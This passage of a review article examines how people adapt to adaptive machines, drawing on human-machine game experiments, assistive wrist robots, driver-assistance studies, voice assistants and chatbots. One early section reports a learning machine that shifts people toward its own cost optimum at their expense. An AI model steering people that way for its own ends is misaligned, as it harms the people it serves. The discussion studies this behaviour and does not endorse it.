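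The third machine adjusted L without modelling people. It tried two slightly different values, compared its own cost under each and moved towards the one with the lower cost. After ten rounds, people's average position was close to zero, the machine's optimum. The theory explains why they would stay there. For a person at zero, a small move to the right directly adds 2/15 per unit to their cost. It also raises m, which reduces their cost by 22/75 times L per unit. The two effects cancel when L is 5/11, so at that value the person has no reason to leave zero. People were still choosing the best position available to them under the rule the machine had chosen.

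The evidence that people reached the machine's optimum is weaker than the evidence that they moved towards it. The tests found no significant difference from zero, but with only 20 people and p-values of 0.06 and 0.07, they could have missed a small difference. The machine's multiple was also significantly above 5/11 still. Repeats with a different starting multiple and with nine different machine optima gave similar results, so a fluke is unlikely. The person's cost at the machine's optimum is 0.096, which is more than the 0.080 they get by leading but well below the 0.144 at the Nash point.

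Chasnov and colleagues note that people could in principle counter such a machine by reasoning about its learning rule too, and that the machine could then reason about theirs, and so on without end. They saw no sign of this in the experiments. They also suggest that learning algorithms may need limits where a machine's goals conflict with people's.

### What would a static learner infer?

The researchers assigned the person's cost function and never changed it, yet people's average positions ranged from about −0.2 to more than 0.2. Suppose a static learner knows the whole function except b, the coefficient of h, whose true value is 2/15. If the learner assumes that people treat m as fixed, it expects h = m/3 − b and calculates b as m/3 − h. At the Nash point this gives the correct value, 2/15. At the Stackelberg point it gives −2/15, and the learner would conclude that the person had gone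 from disliking moving right to liking it. At the machine's optimum it gives zero, as if the person no longer cared.

All three answers come from people with the same goal. Changing a machine's learning rule can greatly change how people act without changing what they want, so a change in their actions is not by itself evidence that their values have changed.

A learner can avoid the mistake if its model of the person includes the machine's rule. When the machine copies the person, the person's best position satisfies (4/5)h + b − 22/75 = 0. Putting in h = 0.2 gives b = 2/15 again. Engineers know their own machine's rule, so this correction is easier to make than the one for the kitchen robot, where somebody had to find out how much effort leaning round the arm took. The correction assumes that people have noticed how the machine responds, which may depend on what they can see.

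### The effect of speed and display

Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, tested this by changing the display. They extended the game so that the person, the AI or both controlled two numbers instead of one. Each version had 30 participants. Some participants had to keep a circle small, and its size showed only their current cost. As before, these participants moved from near the Nash point to near the Stackelberg point as the AI adjusted faster.

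Another 30 people, who played only the version with two numbers on each side, saw a grid of dots around the cursor, shaded to show the cost of each nearby position if the AI stayed where it was. These people generally ended up closer to the Nash point. The researchers suggest that people trusted the dots when the AI moved slowly, because the dots were then nearly right, and paid more attention to the colour at the cursor when the AI moved fast. At one middle speed, people's costs rose, against the downward trend at the other speeds. More information about their own costs had apparently drawn them away from the position where they could lead.

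The displays also differed in sampling rate, which complicates the comparison between them. The program took 60 samples a second with the circle and 24 with the dots. If the AI updated once per sample, as the published algorithm suggests, then at the same nominal speed it moved more slowly for people who saw the dots, which would by itself push them towards the Nash point. Whatever the cause, a learner that infers values from this game would need to account for which display people saw, since the cost function was the same for both.

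### Finding what suits a person without inferring their values

If a person's cost function is so easy to infer wrongly, a machine that only needs to help might do better not to infer it. *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025) presents a method for a machine that is meant to minimise the person's cost but can observe only the person's actions.

In the simplest version, the person's cost is ½h² + ½m², which is lowest when both numbers are zero. Suppose the machine's first estimate of the best point is 0 for the person and 0.6 for itself. It runs two short trials:

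- It holds still at 0.6. The person goes to 0, which becomes the new estimate for h.
- It moves one for one with the person, so that m = h + 0.6. The person can now bring m down, but only by moving away from their own best position. They compromise at h = −0.3, which puts m at 0.3, and this becomes the new estimate for m.

The next round brings the estimate for m to 0.15, and each later round halves it again. In effect, the machine lets the person move it and records its new position.

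The researchers tested this version on 80 people, with the machine starting from eight wrong estimates. They also tested versions with more numbers to control on three further groups of 20. In all of these tests, the machine's estimates moved close to the person's true optimum within ten rounds, which closely matched simulations. The paper doesn't prove that the method always converges, and leaves the conditions for convergence to future work.

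The method avoids the static learner's error because it never explains the person's behaviour. It still relies on a modest human model, in which people quickly find their best response to whatever rule the machine is following. It finds the best point but does not show how the person would trade one thing against another if that point became unavailable. If the best point later moved, the machine could follow it but could not distinguish whether the person had tired, learned a better technique or wanted something different.

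### Assistance for the wrist

A robot that moves someone's arm has to predict what the person will do over the next second or so, so a single best point isn't enough. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* (Hafs, Farr and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller that infers the person's cost function while they move. In the test, people wore a motorised brace on the right wrist and moved the wrist up and down to follow a target on a screen, with a one-kilogram load to make the movement harder.

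The controller assumes that the person minimises a weighted sum of tracking error and effort. It fixes the weight on effort at 1 and estimates the weight on tracking error from the last quarter of a second of movement. It then calculates a Nash equilibrium between the person and the robot for the next 1.5 seconds, applies only the first command from that plan and starts again. The robot's objective includes the person's effort as well as its own, and a setting from 0 to 1 controls the balance between them. At 0 the robot weighs its own effort three times as heavily as the person's, and at 1 it weighs the person's effort three times as heavily as its own.

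In a first test with ten people, the estimated accuracy weight rose while they were tracking the target and dropped quickly when they were told to relax. In a second test, 20 people had five assisted trials of two minutes each, and the estimates settled in about 20 seconds. This doesn't show how long people take to adapt, because the estimate started each trial from the same preset value and the software needed some of that time to move away from it. Coordination between the person's force and the robot's kept improving from the first assisted trial to the last, which suggests that people were still learning well after the first 20 seconds.

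In a third test, the same 20 people worked with four levels of assistance. As assistance increased, they used less force and their estimated accuracy weight fell, although the difference between settings of 0 and 0.5 was not significant. They followed the target about as accurately at every level. A static learner would infer from the lower weight that people with more help cared less about accuracy.

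That might be true in a sense, because nobody told people how hard to try, and they may have been content to leave the work to the robot. But the controller already allows for the robot's contribution when it estimates the weight. If people had kept the same trade-off between accuracy and effort, and the model of them had been right, the estimate should have stayed the same. So either the trade-off changed or the model is wrong in a way that depends on the assistance. The model does appear imperfect, since its predictions of people's force were off by about 0.3 newton-metres on average and were mostly too low. Hafs and colleagues use the weight to measure how involved a person is in the task, which seems safer than using it to measure what they value.

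The individual differences are more encouraging for anyone who wants to learn about a particular person, because about 74 per cent of the variation in the second test's settled estimates was between people. The other 26 per cent was between trials by the same person. People whose weight was above average with little assistance also tended to have an above-average weight at a setting of 0.7. At full assistance this pattern disappeared and people behaved more alike, so a robot that does nearly all the work gets little information about the person it is helping.

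Hafs and colleagues see their results as compelling evidence that people control such interactions much as game theory describes. People clearly did adjust to the robot. But the controller sets the accuracy weight to make the person's movements look as much as possible like one side of a Nash equilibrium, and a wide range of behaviour could fit. Chasnov and colleagues' experiments are stronger evidence because the cost functions fixed the predicted positions in advance.

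### Do the results carry over to people's own goals?

In the bar and circle games, people had no reason to care about the outcome except that the researchers had asked them to. Isa and colleagues call this a key limitation of their 2025 experiments, but point out that it removes any doubt about what people were trying to minimise. The games also continuously showed people their own cost, which someone choosing a film or wording a message to a chatbot doesn't see. In most games, the person and the machine each controlled one or two numbers, and trials lasted between 10 and 40 seconds. Chasnov and colleagues repeated their three experiments with cost functions of a different mathematical shape and again found the predicted shifts, which makes it less likely that the results depend on the particular formulas, though the researchers still set the goal.

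The best evidence about goals people bring to a task themselves comes from physical effort. In the wrist study, the researchers assigned the target, but each person chose how much effort to put into following it, and that choice shifted with the robot's setting. Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009), in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, had pairs of people play physical versions of textbook games in which they tried to minimise their effort. One was the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by being selfish but both do better if they cooperate. The pairs mostly ended up at Nash equilibria. When one person played both roles, one with each hand, they found the cooperative solution. So people reach these equilibria with each other as well as with a machine, at least when they are trying to minimise physical effort.

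Kumar and colleagues also list a 2022 experiment that applied game theory to an interface controlled by muscle signals. All of these studies concern movement, though, and the participants in the wrist study were young adults with no known impairments. Hafs and colleagues say they don't know how the controller would work with, for example, stroke patients, whose muscles may resist it.

Isa and colleagues propose walking with a powered leg brace as a next test. People tend to walk in a way that uses little energy, and researchers can measure energy use from a person's breathing. They could use this to check whether the machine had found the person's real optimum or had assigned them one. The same check would be much harder to run on a recommender, because there is no independent measurement of how much someone wanted to see a film.

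## How do drivers change when the car assists them?

Unlike the bar and circle games, driving provides evidence from people who pursue their own goals over weeks or months. Drivers want to arrive safely without spending too much time or effort, and a car that takes over some of the work changes how they pursue those goals.

Road-safety researchers use the term "behavioural adaptation", which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defined in 1990 as behaviour that may follow a change to the road, the vehicle or the user and that was "not intended by the initiators of the change". A driver who follows the car in front more closely because a collision warning will sound is adapting in this sense, whereas one who brakes when the warning sounds is doing what the engineers intended. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026) adopt this definition in *Behavioural adaptation in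 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*. The 60 Australian drivers they interviewed described mostly unwelcome adaptations and a few welcome ones.

### Why would a driver adapt?

One explanation is risk compensation, in which people who feel better protected take more risks. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios cite a 1997 study in which drivers with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front more closely. One of their own interviewees normally drove 10 km/h below the speed limit, but chose the limit when setting adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and keeps a gap to the car ahead. This driver may care about safety as much as before, because someone who wants both to be safe and to save time will drive faster if a crash seems less likely.

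Trust is a belief about what the system can do. It tends to grow as long as the system works, and it can come to exceed the system's real abilities. *I will raise my hand and say ‘I over-trust Autopilot’* (2024) connects misuse of partly automated cars with this kind of mismatch. Similarly, AAA Foundation's *Literature Review of Behavioral Adaptations to Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2016) describes drivers' reactions as depending on how accurately they understand the system.

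Complacent drivers stop checking what the car is doing. One interviewee, using cruise control, came to a halt at traffic lights and couldn't remember how. At other times the same driver had to brake quickly at a red light, because the system stops only for a car in front and there wasn't one.

Drivers also learn the system's limits. One interviewee, who sometimes took both hands off the wheel, knew that the car would beep after about a kilometre. A driver like this may understand the system accurately, including what misuse it allows.

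Each of these explanations implies a different change in behaviour. Risk compensation would affect speed and following distance, and complacency would affect where drivers look. Drivers who have learned the system's limits would time their behaviour to those limits, and change it if the limits changed. All of this could happen without a change in drivers' values.

### A month with Autopilot

In *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024), Mueller, Gershon and colleagues studied 14 people who each used a 2020 Tesla Model 3 as their own car for a month. None had driven a partly automated car before. Tesla's Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Each person had half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour on the road. Together they drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, while cameras recorded them.

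The car checked for hands on the wheel by measuring torque, the turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected too little, a blue light flashed and the central screen showed a request to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver did nothing for about 15 seconds, the car added a tone, then two tones, then a continuous one. By then it was slowing down and had locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

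The drivers set off 3,858 alerts and ended 98 per cent of them at the first, silent level. The other 72 escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-level alerts per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a first-level alert | 3.45 s | 3.08 s |
| Time to put a hand back on the wheel | 2.77 s | 2.81 s |
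| Alerts that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

Escalated alerts became rarer, but first-level alerts became more common. The researchers coded what drivers did from ten seconds before each alert to ten seconds after it. Around first-level alerts, the share of time with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1. The share spent looking away from both the road and the screen rose by 9 points, as did the share spent on activities such as handling a phone or eating. Once an alert was over, drivers took their hands off again about a second sooner.

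Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned when they could do other things, and that they learned to respond to alerts more quickly. The evidence for faster responses is mixed. First-level alerts got slightly shorter, but drivers with their hands off the wheel took as long as ever to put a hand back on it. Drivers seem mainly to have learned how long they could ignore the car before it did something they disliked.

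Nine of the 16 lockouts came in the first week and only one in the last, which the researchers see as a sign that lockouts deter misuse. But one driver accounted for 12 of the 16, so this pattern is mostly evidence about one person. Some of the lockouts may also not have begun with misuse. The video showed the driver's hands in nine lockouts, and in eight of those at least one hand was on the wheel when the alerts started. Some of these drivers may not have realised that touching the wheel was not enough.

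### How did steering torque change its meaning?

Autopilot could not observe whether a driver was paying attention, so its designers used hands on the wheel as a stand-in for attention, and torque as a stand-in for hands. Both stand-ins were unreliable from the start. In week 1, drivers already had a hand on the wheel at the beginning of 80 per cent of alerts, but were not turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Most early alerts were therefore false alarms, at least about hands.

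Multiplying the shares in the table by the alert rates shows roughly how alerts changed between week 1 and week 4. Alerts to drivers with a hand on the wheel fell from about 210 to about 140 per 1,000 miles, while alerts to drivers with both hands off rose from about 50 to about 190. These estimates assume that the alerts where the camera could see the driver's hands were typical. Drivers who held the wheel had apparently learned to move it enough to avoid alerts, and drivers had also learned that they could let go. As a result, the usual reason for an alert changed from a light grip to no grip at all.

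A driver's response to an alert is also weak evidence of attention. Drivers ended two thirds of alerts by nudging the steering wheel, occasionally with a knee. They ended another 14 per cent with the small scroll wheels that adjust settings such as speed, which Autopilot counted as a sign of engagement. Drivers can do either without looking at the road. The alert also drew their eyes away from the road, because the message was on the central screen. They looked at the road 77 per cent of the time just before a first-level alert and 56 per cent during it.

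An invented example shows how much less a nudge can reveal about a driver's attention after drivers adapt. Suppose that drivers are attentive 80 per cent of the time, and that they respond promptly to 95 per cent of alerts when attentive and 40 per cent when inattentive. A prompt nudge then raises the probability that the driver is attentive from 80 to 90 per cent. Suppose that after a month, drivers have learned to respond promptly to 90 per cent of alerts even when inattentive. The same nudge now raises the probability only to 81 per cent, but a car that still uses the original figures will calculate 90.

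This is an example of people learning to meet a measured criterion, a problem that researchers have modelled formally. A better sensor may not solve it. UN Regulation No. 171, from 2024, requires newly approved systems of this kind to monitor the driver's gaze and warn a driver who looks away for more than five seconds. Gaze indicates attention more directly than torque does, but drivers could also learn to look back within five seconds.

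The study had only fourteen drivers, twelve of them men. They averaged 276 alerts each, with a standard deviation of 381, so a few drivers must have produced a large share of the data. For about a third of first-level alerts, the video did not show clearly where the driver was looking. The researchers coded behaviour only around alerts, so they could not say how often people looked away or let go of the wheel over a whole trip. There was no control group, and the drivers were new to the car as well as to Autopilot, so some of the change could have come from getting used to a Tesla.

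### Three groups in the same model of Volvo

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) compared the same people driving with and without automation, and coded more than alerts. The researchers lent Volvo S90s to 29 drivers in the Boston area for four weeks each and analysed driving above 25 miles per hour on motorways and similar roads. The cars had Pilot Assist, which steers and controls speed much as Autopilot does. During the study, Volvo dealers installed two software updates that the researchers had not requested, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups by the software they had used.

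The table shows the share of time drivers spent on side tasks that need their eyes and hands, such as using a phone or the car's screen, eating and grooming.

| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (before both updates) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| B (between the updates) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
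| C (after both updates) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

In the first two weeks, groups A and B spent less time on side tasks with Pilot Assist than when driving manually, but in the last two weeks they spent more, as we would expect if they had come to trust it. Group C spent about a third of its Pilot Assist time on side tasks throughout.

The groups also adapted in different ways. Group A drove with both hands off the wheel for 0.5 per cent of its Pilot Assist time in the first two weeks and 6.2 per cent in the last two. Group B hardly ever let go of the wheel. Its members spent far more of their time on things like eating and grooming, and less on electronics.

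The study cannot separate several possible explanations for group C's behaviour. One is the software. The first update, in 2017, kept the automatic steering engaged in places where it used to drop out, such as curves and exits without lane markings. The second, in 2018, made the reminders to hold the wheel more urgent. Group C's training also emphasised the benefits of the system, while the training for groups A and B drew on Volvo material that emphasised its limits. The researchers had also changed their recruitment criteria, and group C drove more than twice as much as either of the other groups. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, the published version of the study, suggests that people may adapt sooner if they drive a lot on roads where the system works well.

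The figures for groups A and B are also based on very little driving. In the last two weeks, the ten members of group B used Pilot Assist for a total of about 36 minutes, so their 24.7 per cent represents about nine minutes of side tasks. Group A's increases in hands-off driving and in tasks such as eating were statistically significant, but its overall increase in side tasks was not. Group C's figures are more reliable because it used Pilot Assist for almost 26 hours.

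For modelling human behaviour, the differences between groups matter as much as the change over time. Groups A and C drove the same kind of car in the same metropolitan area, but a model fitted to group A's first two weeks with Pilot Assist would have predicted less than a fifth of the side tasks that group C did in its first two weeks.

### Why might two warnings have opposite effects?

Many cars warn the driver without taking over any of the driving. Yang, Agarwal and Konana (2025) studied the effects of such warnings in *General Behavioral Impact of Smart System Warnings*, using sensor data from a large carmaker. The data covered 195,743 vehicles sold in 2018 and 2019, according to *Driving Assistance Systems Could Backfire*, an account from Agarwal's business school, Texas McCombs.

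Drivers with blind-spot detection, which shows a light when another vehicle is alongside, braked hard 6.76 per cent less often per day and sped 9.34 per cent less often than drivers without any of the warnings. Lane-departure and forward-collision warnings, which demand an immediate response, increased hard braking by 5.65 per cent and speeding by 5.34 per cent. New Atlas' *Your car’s 'safety' bleeps may actually degrade safe driving* explains that "speeding" here means driving more than one standard deviation above the average speed on the same stretch of road, not breaking the limit, and that hard braking means losing more than 6 miles per hour in a second.

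Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to how people process the warnings. A blind-spot light leaves drivers time to think, so they can learn from it and become more careful. An urgent warning triggers an automatic reaction, so they learn little from it and may come to feel that the car will catch their mistakes. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because the sensors recorded only how the cars moved. New Atlas reports that the effects differed between men and women as the researchers had predicted.

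Other explanations are possible. Some of the additional hard braking may have been drivers responding correctly to collision warnings, though this would not explain the speeding. Buyers also chose their cars, and cautious people may be more likely to choose blind-spot detection alone. The researchers controlled for vehicle features and driver demographics, but these may not capture how cautious a driver is.

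The change over time is therefore better evidence of adaptation than the averages are. If speeding differed only because different people bought the cars, the difference should have been there from the first month and stayed about the same. But Texas McCombs reports that drivers sped 0.40 per cent less often for each additional month with blind-spot detection and 0.32 per cent more often for each additional month with lane-departure warnings.

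Drivers' adaptation offset only a small part of the warnings' benefit. Lane-departure and forward-collision warnings together reduced collisions by 15 per cent, and blind-spot detection reduced them by 19 per cent, New Atlas reports. Yang and colleagues calculate that the additional hard braking reduced the safety benefit of the urgent warnings by 1.71 per cent, and that the additional speeding reduced it by 1.66 per cent.

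### When do drivers stay the same or improve?

*A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle Automation* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) gives the best reason to be careful with the Tesla results. The study followed 30 newcomers to partial automation for six to eight weeks. As in the Tesla study, the cars issued more warnings over time and drivers did more side tasks. But the study found no sign that side tasks increased more with the automation on than off. The drivers may simply have grown more comfortable doing other things in these particular cars. The Volvo data are partly consistent with this, because groups A and C also did significantly more side tasks in their last two weeks of manual driving.

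Strayer and colleagues also tested the drivers on two stretches of motorway before and after those weeks. At first, driving with the automation seemed to take more effort than driving manually. After those weeks, the drivers put less effort into driving with it, but only on the easier stretch. They were also less likely to use the automation where driving was more demanding. This looks more like people learning when they can relax than a general loss of caution.

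US DOT's *Simulator Study Found That Drivers Directed More Attention to the Road Ahead* (2022) describes a study for the Federal Highway Administration in which 48 people drove a simulator in four sessions over two weeks. One group had lane-keeping assistance, one had a form of cruise control in which cars exchange data, one had both and one had neither. In the first and last sessions, drivers faced an unexpected emergency, such as a deer crossing the road. Between those sessions, the crash rate fell in three groups, including the one without assistance, but rose from 75.0 to 91.7 per cent in the group with lane-keeping alone. None of these changes was statistically significant.

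The study found no evidence that practice with the systems impaired emergency responses, but it could easily have missed such an effect. If the groups were equal in size, the rise with lane-keeping amounts to two more crashes among 12 people. The event was also so difficult that 11 of 12 people without assistance crashed in the first session, which left little room for a system to increase crashes. The study showed more clearly that people with the cruise control, alone or with lane-keeping, looked through the windscreen more after the first session. They may have switched from monitoring their speed to watching the road.

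Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios cite further studies that found little change. In a 2014 study, adaptive cruise control had no significant effect on speed or following distance. In a 2011 simulator study, drivers did no more side tasks than before, although they reacted more slowly in critical situations. Drivers can also get better at using a system. In *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers’ Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System* (Muslim and Itoh, 2021), 42 participants came to understand and respond to the system better over about a month.

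One of the Australian interviewees kept a greater distance from the car in front to avoid setting off the collision warning. Like the Tesla drivers, this driver had learned what triggers an alert. Drivers can prevent a torque sensor's alert by nudging the steering wheel, but a collision warning depends on how close the next car is and how fast the gap is closing, so the easiest way to avoid one is to drive more safely.

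### What happens when the assistance is off?

Some adaptations last after drivers stop using the system. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios describe a 2019 study by Miller and Boyle, in which drivers who had used lane-keeping assistance kept taking long glances away from the road after they returned to manual driving. In their own interviews, one driver was used to a blind-spot light and, in a car without one, took the lack of a signal to mean that nothing was there. Another, reversing a son's car, forgot it had no parking sensors and stopped millimetres from a pole.

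In the kitchen example, watching what the person takes when the robot is away could show whether they still want the left cup, but the drivers' experience shows that this kind of test can give the wrong answer. With the assistance off, a static learner would see no reason in the situation for the long glances and would infer that the driver now cared less about safety. Yet the driver who nearly hit the pole cared as much about safety as before. Taking a system away removes the difficulties it causes and the help it gives, but people's habits and expectations remain for a while, and lost skills may take practice to recover. The interviews can't show how long these effects last, and they depend on what people remember and are willing to admit.

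### People outside the car

Automated cars can also change the behaviour of people outside them. *Behavioral adaptation in mixed traffic* (2026) concludes that plans for introducing automated vehicles need to account for how nearby human drivers adapt. Pedestrians may have even more reason to change. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), the planning scholar Adam Millard-Ball analysed a street crossing as a game of chicken, in which each side wants to go first but both lose badly if neither gives way. Pedestrians usually wait because a human driver might be distracted, drunk or unwilling to stop. If a driverless car always yields, pedestrians can step out whenever they like.

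An example with invented numbers shows how sharp the change could be. Suppose a pedestrian values crossing at once at 1 and being hit at −10,000. Crossing is then worthwhile if the chance of being hit is below 1 in 10,000. The pedestrian therefore waits if 1 in 1,000 human drivers would fail to stop, but crosses if only 1 in 100,000 driverless cars would. The pedestrian's values are the same in both cases, but with driverless cars the pedestrian leads and the car follows, in the terms of the bar game.

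Millard-Ball thought this could help make neighbourhoods friendlier to pedestrians. It could also slow driverless cars down so much in busy streets that fewer people would want to use them.

The argument assumes that pedestrians can tell which cars are driverless. In the example, a pedestrian who couldn't tell would keep waiting until about nine in ten cars were driverless, because until then human drivers would make crossing too dangerous. Courtesy, traffic law and habit could also keep people on the kerb. Millard-Ball's conclusion comes from a model. To test it, researchers would have to observe the same crossings as driverless cars become common, and count separately how many people step out in front of driverless and human-driven cars.

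If he is right, a driverless car that predicts pedestrians' behaviour from old recordings of traffic with human drivers will overestimate how many pedestrians will wait. Its engineers could refit the model, or make the car yield less often so that people go back to waiting. The second option works only if pedestrians believe the car might not stop.

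## How do people change their speech and phrasing for voice assistants and chatbots?

People speak and write differently to a machine than to each other, so voice assistants and customer-service chatbots can make mistakes if their developers train them on conversations between people. A driverless car trained on old recordings of pedestrians can have the same problem.

### Speaking to Alexa

In *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech* (Cohn, Barreda and colleagues, 2024), 68 adults, mostly of college age, and 49 children aged 7 to 12 talked to a person and to Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, over a video call. The person or Alexa asked for a word from a list, and the participant read out a sentence such as "The word is pig". The listener then either repeated the word correctly or said it had misunderstood and offered two words, such as "pick or pig", and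 in both cases asked to hear the sentence again. Alexa and the person followed the same script, and each misheard 4 of the 24 words.

People spoke slightly more slowly and at a slightly higher pitch to Alexa. In the fitted model, sentences to Alexa took roughly 10 per cent longer to say, and their pitch was higher by less than a fifth of a semitone. Adults relied more on slowing down and children more on raising their pitch. After a mishearing, people slowed down and raised their pitch for both listeners, but the rise in pitch was larger with Alexa, especially among children. When the listener had heard correctly, people repeated the sentence faster, but sped up less for Alexa.

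Alexa and the person made the same number of mistakes, so Alexa's performance in the session can't explain the difference. People either expected from the start that Alexa would understand them less well or reacted to its synthetic voice. Cohn and colleagues favour the first explanation. They cite a study in which a voice assistant responded correctly to only half of the requests from children aged 5 to 10, which gives children good reason to expect problems. About half of the participants in each age group thought Alexa seemed at least a little like a real person, but they slowed down and raised their pitch for it about as much as the others did.

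*A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) proposes that speakers articulate more carefully the less they expect the listener to work out without help. Voice devices are a good test of this theory because people can judge a device to be a poor listener based only on what they believe about it. The paper also cites evidence that people raise their pitch for both infants and pets but exaggerate their vowels only for infants, who are learning the language.

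### Changing accent or dialect

Some speakers have to change much more than their pace. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, cite a test in which five companies' speech recognisers made up to twice as many errors with African American speakers as with White speakers. They asked 30 African American users to keep a diary about their experiences with voice technology for two weeks, and 28 said they had changed how they spoke to be understood. One described having to "talk real clear, and don't use slang words like my regular talk". Two thirds said having to do this bothered them.

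The figure of 28 out of 30 shows how people respond once they believe that the errors come from how they speak. It doesn't measure how common this response is, because the researchers chose people who already believed that. The title of *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching*, a paper on older Black adults who used a voice assistant to find health information, makes the same comparison with switching between languages or dialects.

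None of this shows whether the changed speech is easier for a machine to recognise. Alexa's replies in the first experiment were scripted, and the diary study relied on what people reported. The closest evidence comes from *Factors modulating perception and production of speech by AI tools* (Song, Rojas and Pycha, 2025), in which 21 people asked Alexa to spell words, once at their normal pace and once faster. Alexa recognised more words at the normal pace. Unlike human listeners, it showed no sign of improving as it heard more of the same speaker, so any adapting within a session had to come from the person. Song and colleagues also note that earlier recognisers made more errors on both very slow and very fast speech. Slowing down a little may therefore help, but exaggeratedly careful speech could be harder to recognise for a system trained on ordinary speech.

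Dropping a dialect probably helps, since it brings a person's speech closer to what the recogniser handles well, but it also hides how poorly the recogniser handles the dialect. A company that measured accuracy on its users' recordings would count a success each time someone dropped their dialect to be understood. The logs would not record the effort this took, just as the kitchen robot did not record the effort people made to lean round its arm. They would also contain little of the speech that the recogniser most needs in its training data.

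### Writing to a chatbot or to a person

Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared customers' messages to human agents with messages to chatbots built on large language models. They had an AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to people scored 14.5 per cent higher for politeness, 5.3 per cent higher for grammar and 1.4 per cent higher for variety of vocabulary. The two groups of messages did not differ significantly in how informative, clear or emotional they were.

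The researchers do not report checking these scores against human ratings. They also compared separate sets of conversations rather than following the same customers over time, so part of the difference may come from which customers reached a human agent and what they needed.

Zhang and Yu then tested whether the difference in style affects how accurately a model identifies what a customer wants. They trained it on 13,000 opening messages to human agents and tested it on 1,357 messages to chatbots. The table shows how accuracy changed when they altered either the training messages or the test messages.

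| Change | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Train on the originals plus terse and polished rewrites | +2.9% |
| Train only on polished rewrites | −1.8% |
| Train only on terse rewrites | −2.6% |
| Rewrite incoming chatbot messages to resemble messages to people | −1.9% |

Zhang and Yu conclude that models should be trained on messages in varied styles, and that rewriting customers' messages at run time can remove clues to what they meant. But the mixed training set was about three times as large as the others, so some of its benefit may have come from the extra examples.

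Terse rewrites alone did surprisingly badly, given that the researchers designed them to resemble messages to chatbots. One example turns a polite request for help with a trip into "paris next month. flights hotels?" The rewrites seem to have exaggerated how people change their writing for chatbots. They lowered the grammar score by 15.8 per cent and the vocabulary score by 12.8 per cent, whereas real messages to chatbots scored only about 5 and 1 per cent lower than messages to people.

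### Do people copy a chatbot's style?

In conversation, people tend to pick up each other's words, mostly without noticing. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured this in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For any feature of language, such as using a pronoun or a particular noun, the measure is

convergence = P(the reply has the feature, given that the previous message had it) − P(the reply has the feature)

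The table gives average scores for English. A positive score means a speaker uses the feature more than usual just after the other side has used it. Function words are small grammatical words such as "the", "and" and "of".

| Who is replying | Function words | Common nouns |
|---|---|---|
| People talking to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People in everyday dialogues | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| People in technical-support chats | 0.020–0.022 | 0.103–0.104 |
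| ChatGPT talking to people | 0.068 | 0.442 |

People adapted to ChatGPT's style about as much as to another person's. The main exception was negative words such as "not", where they adapted more to ChatGPT. In all eight languages Blevins studied, ChatGPT adapted to its users far more than they adapted to it. So if a user and ChatGPT come to use the same nouns, ChatGPT probably picked them up from the user.

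This is compatible with Zhang and Yu, because Blevins compares each reply with the speaker's own average in the same setting, and that average can be lower with a chatbot. In an invented example, someone uses a polite phrase in 40 per cent of replies to people, and in 44 per cent when the other person has just used one. With a chatbot, the same person uses one in 20 per cent of replies, and in 24 per cent after the chatbot has used one. Convergence is 0.04 in both cases, although the person uses polite phrases half as often with the chatbot.

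The two studies also looked at different stages of the conversation and different features of language. Zhang and Yu examined the early part, when customers explain what they need and the chatbot has had little chance to influence them. The biggest difference they found was in politeness, which Blevins did not measure. People seem to decide in advance how they will generally talk to a machine, then respond to its wording much as they would to a person's.

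### Replaying old prompts on a new model

Jahani and colleagues designed their image experiment to separate how much of the improvement after a model upgrade comes from the model and how much comes from people using it differently. A company can't work this out by comparing its results before and after an upgrade, because both the model and the way people use it have changed.

One group used DALL-E 2 and another used DALL-E 3. A third group also used DALL-E 3, but the language model GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without their knowledge. Each participant wrote at least ten prompts to try to reproduce one of 15 target pictures. The researchers generated ten images from each prompt and used software to score how closely each image matched the target.

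Several weeks later, they ran prompts from the first two groups through both models. The table shows the average score for each combination, relative to old prompts on the old model.

| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written with DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Prompts written with DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

The top row compares the two models on the same prompts. The people who wrote those prompts had never seen DALL-E 3's results in the experiment, so the gain of 0.0084 must come from the model. The right-hand column compares the two groups' prompts when both are run on DALL-E 3. Random assignment made the groups alike on average, so the further gain of 0.0079 comes from what people learned to write while using DALL-E 3. Allowing for rounding, these gains match the researchers' split of 51 per cent from the model and 49 per cent from the prompts.

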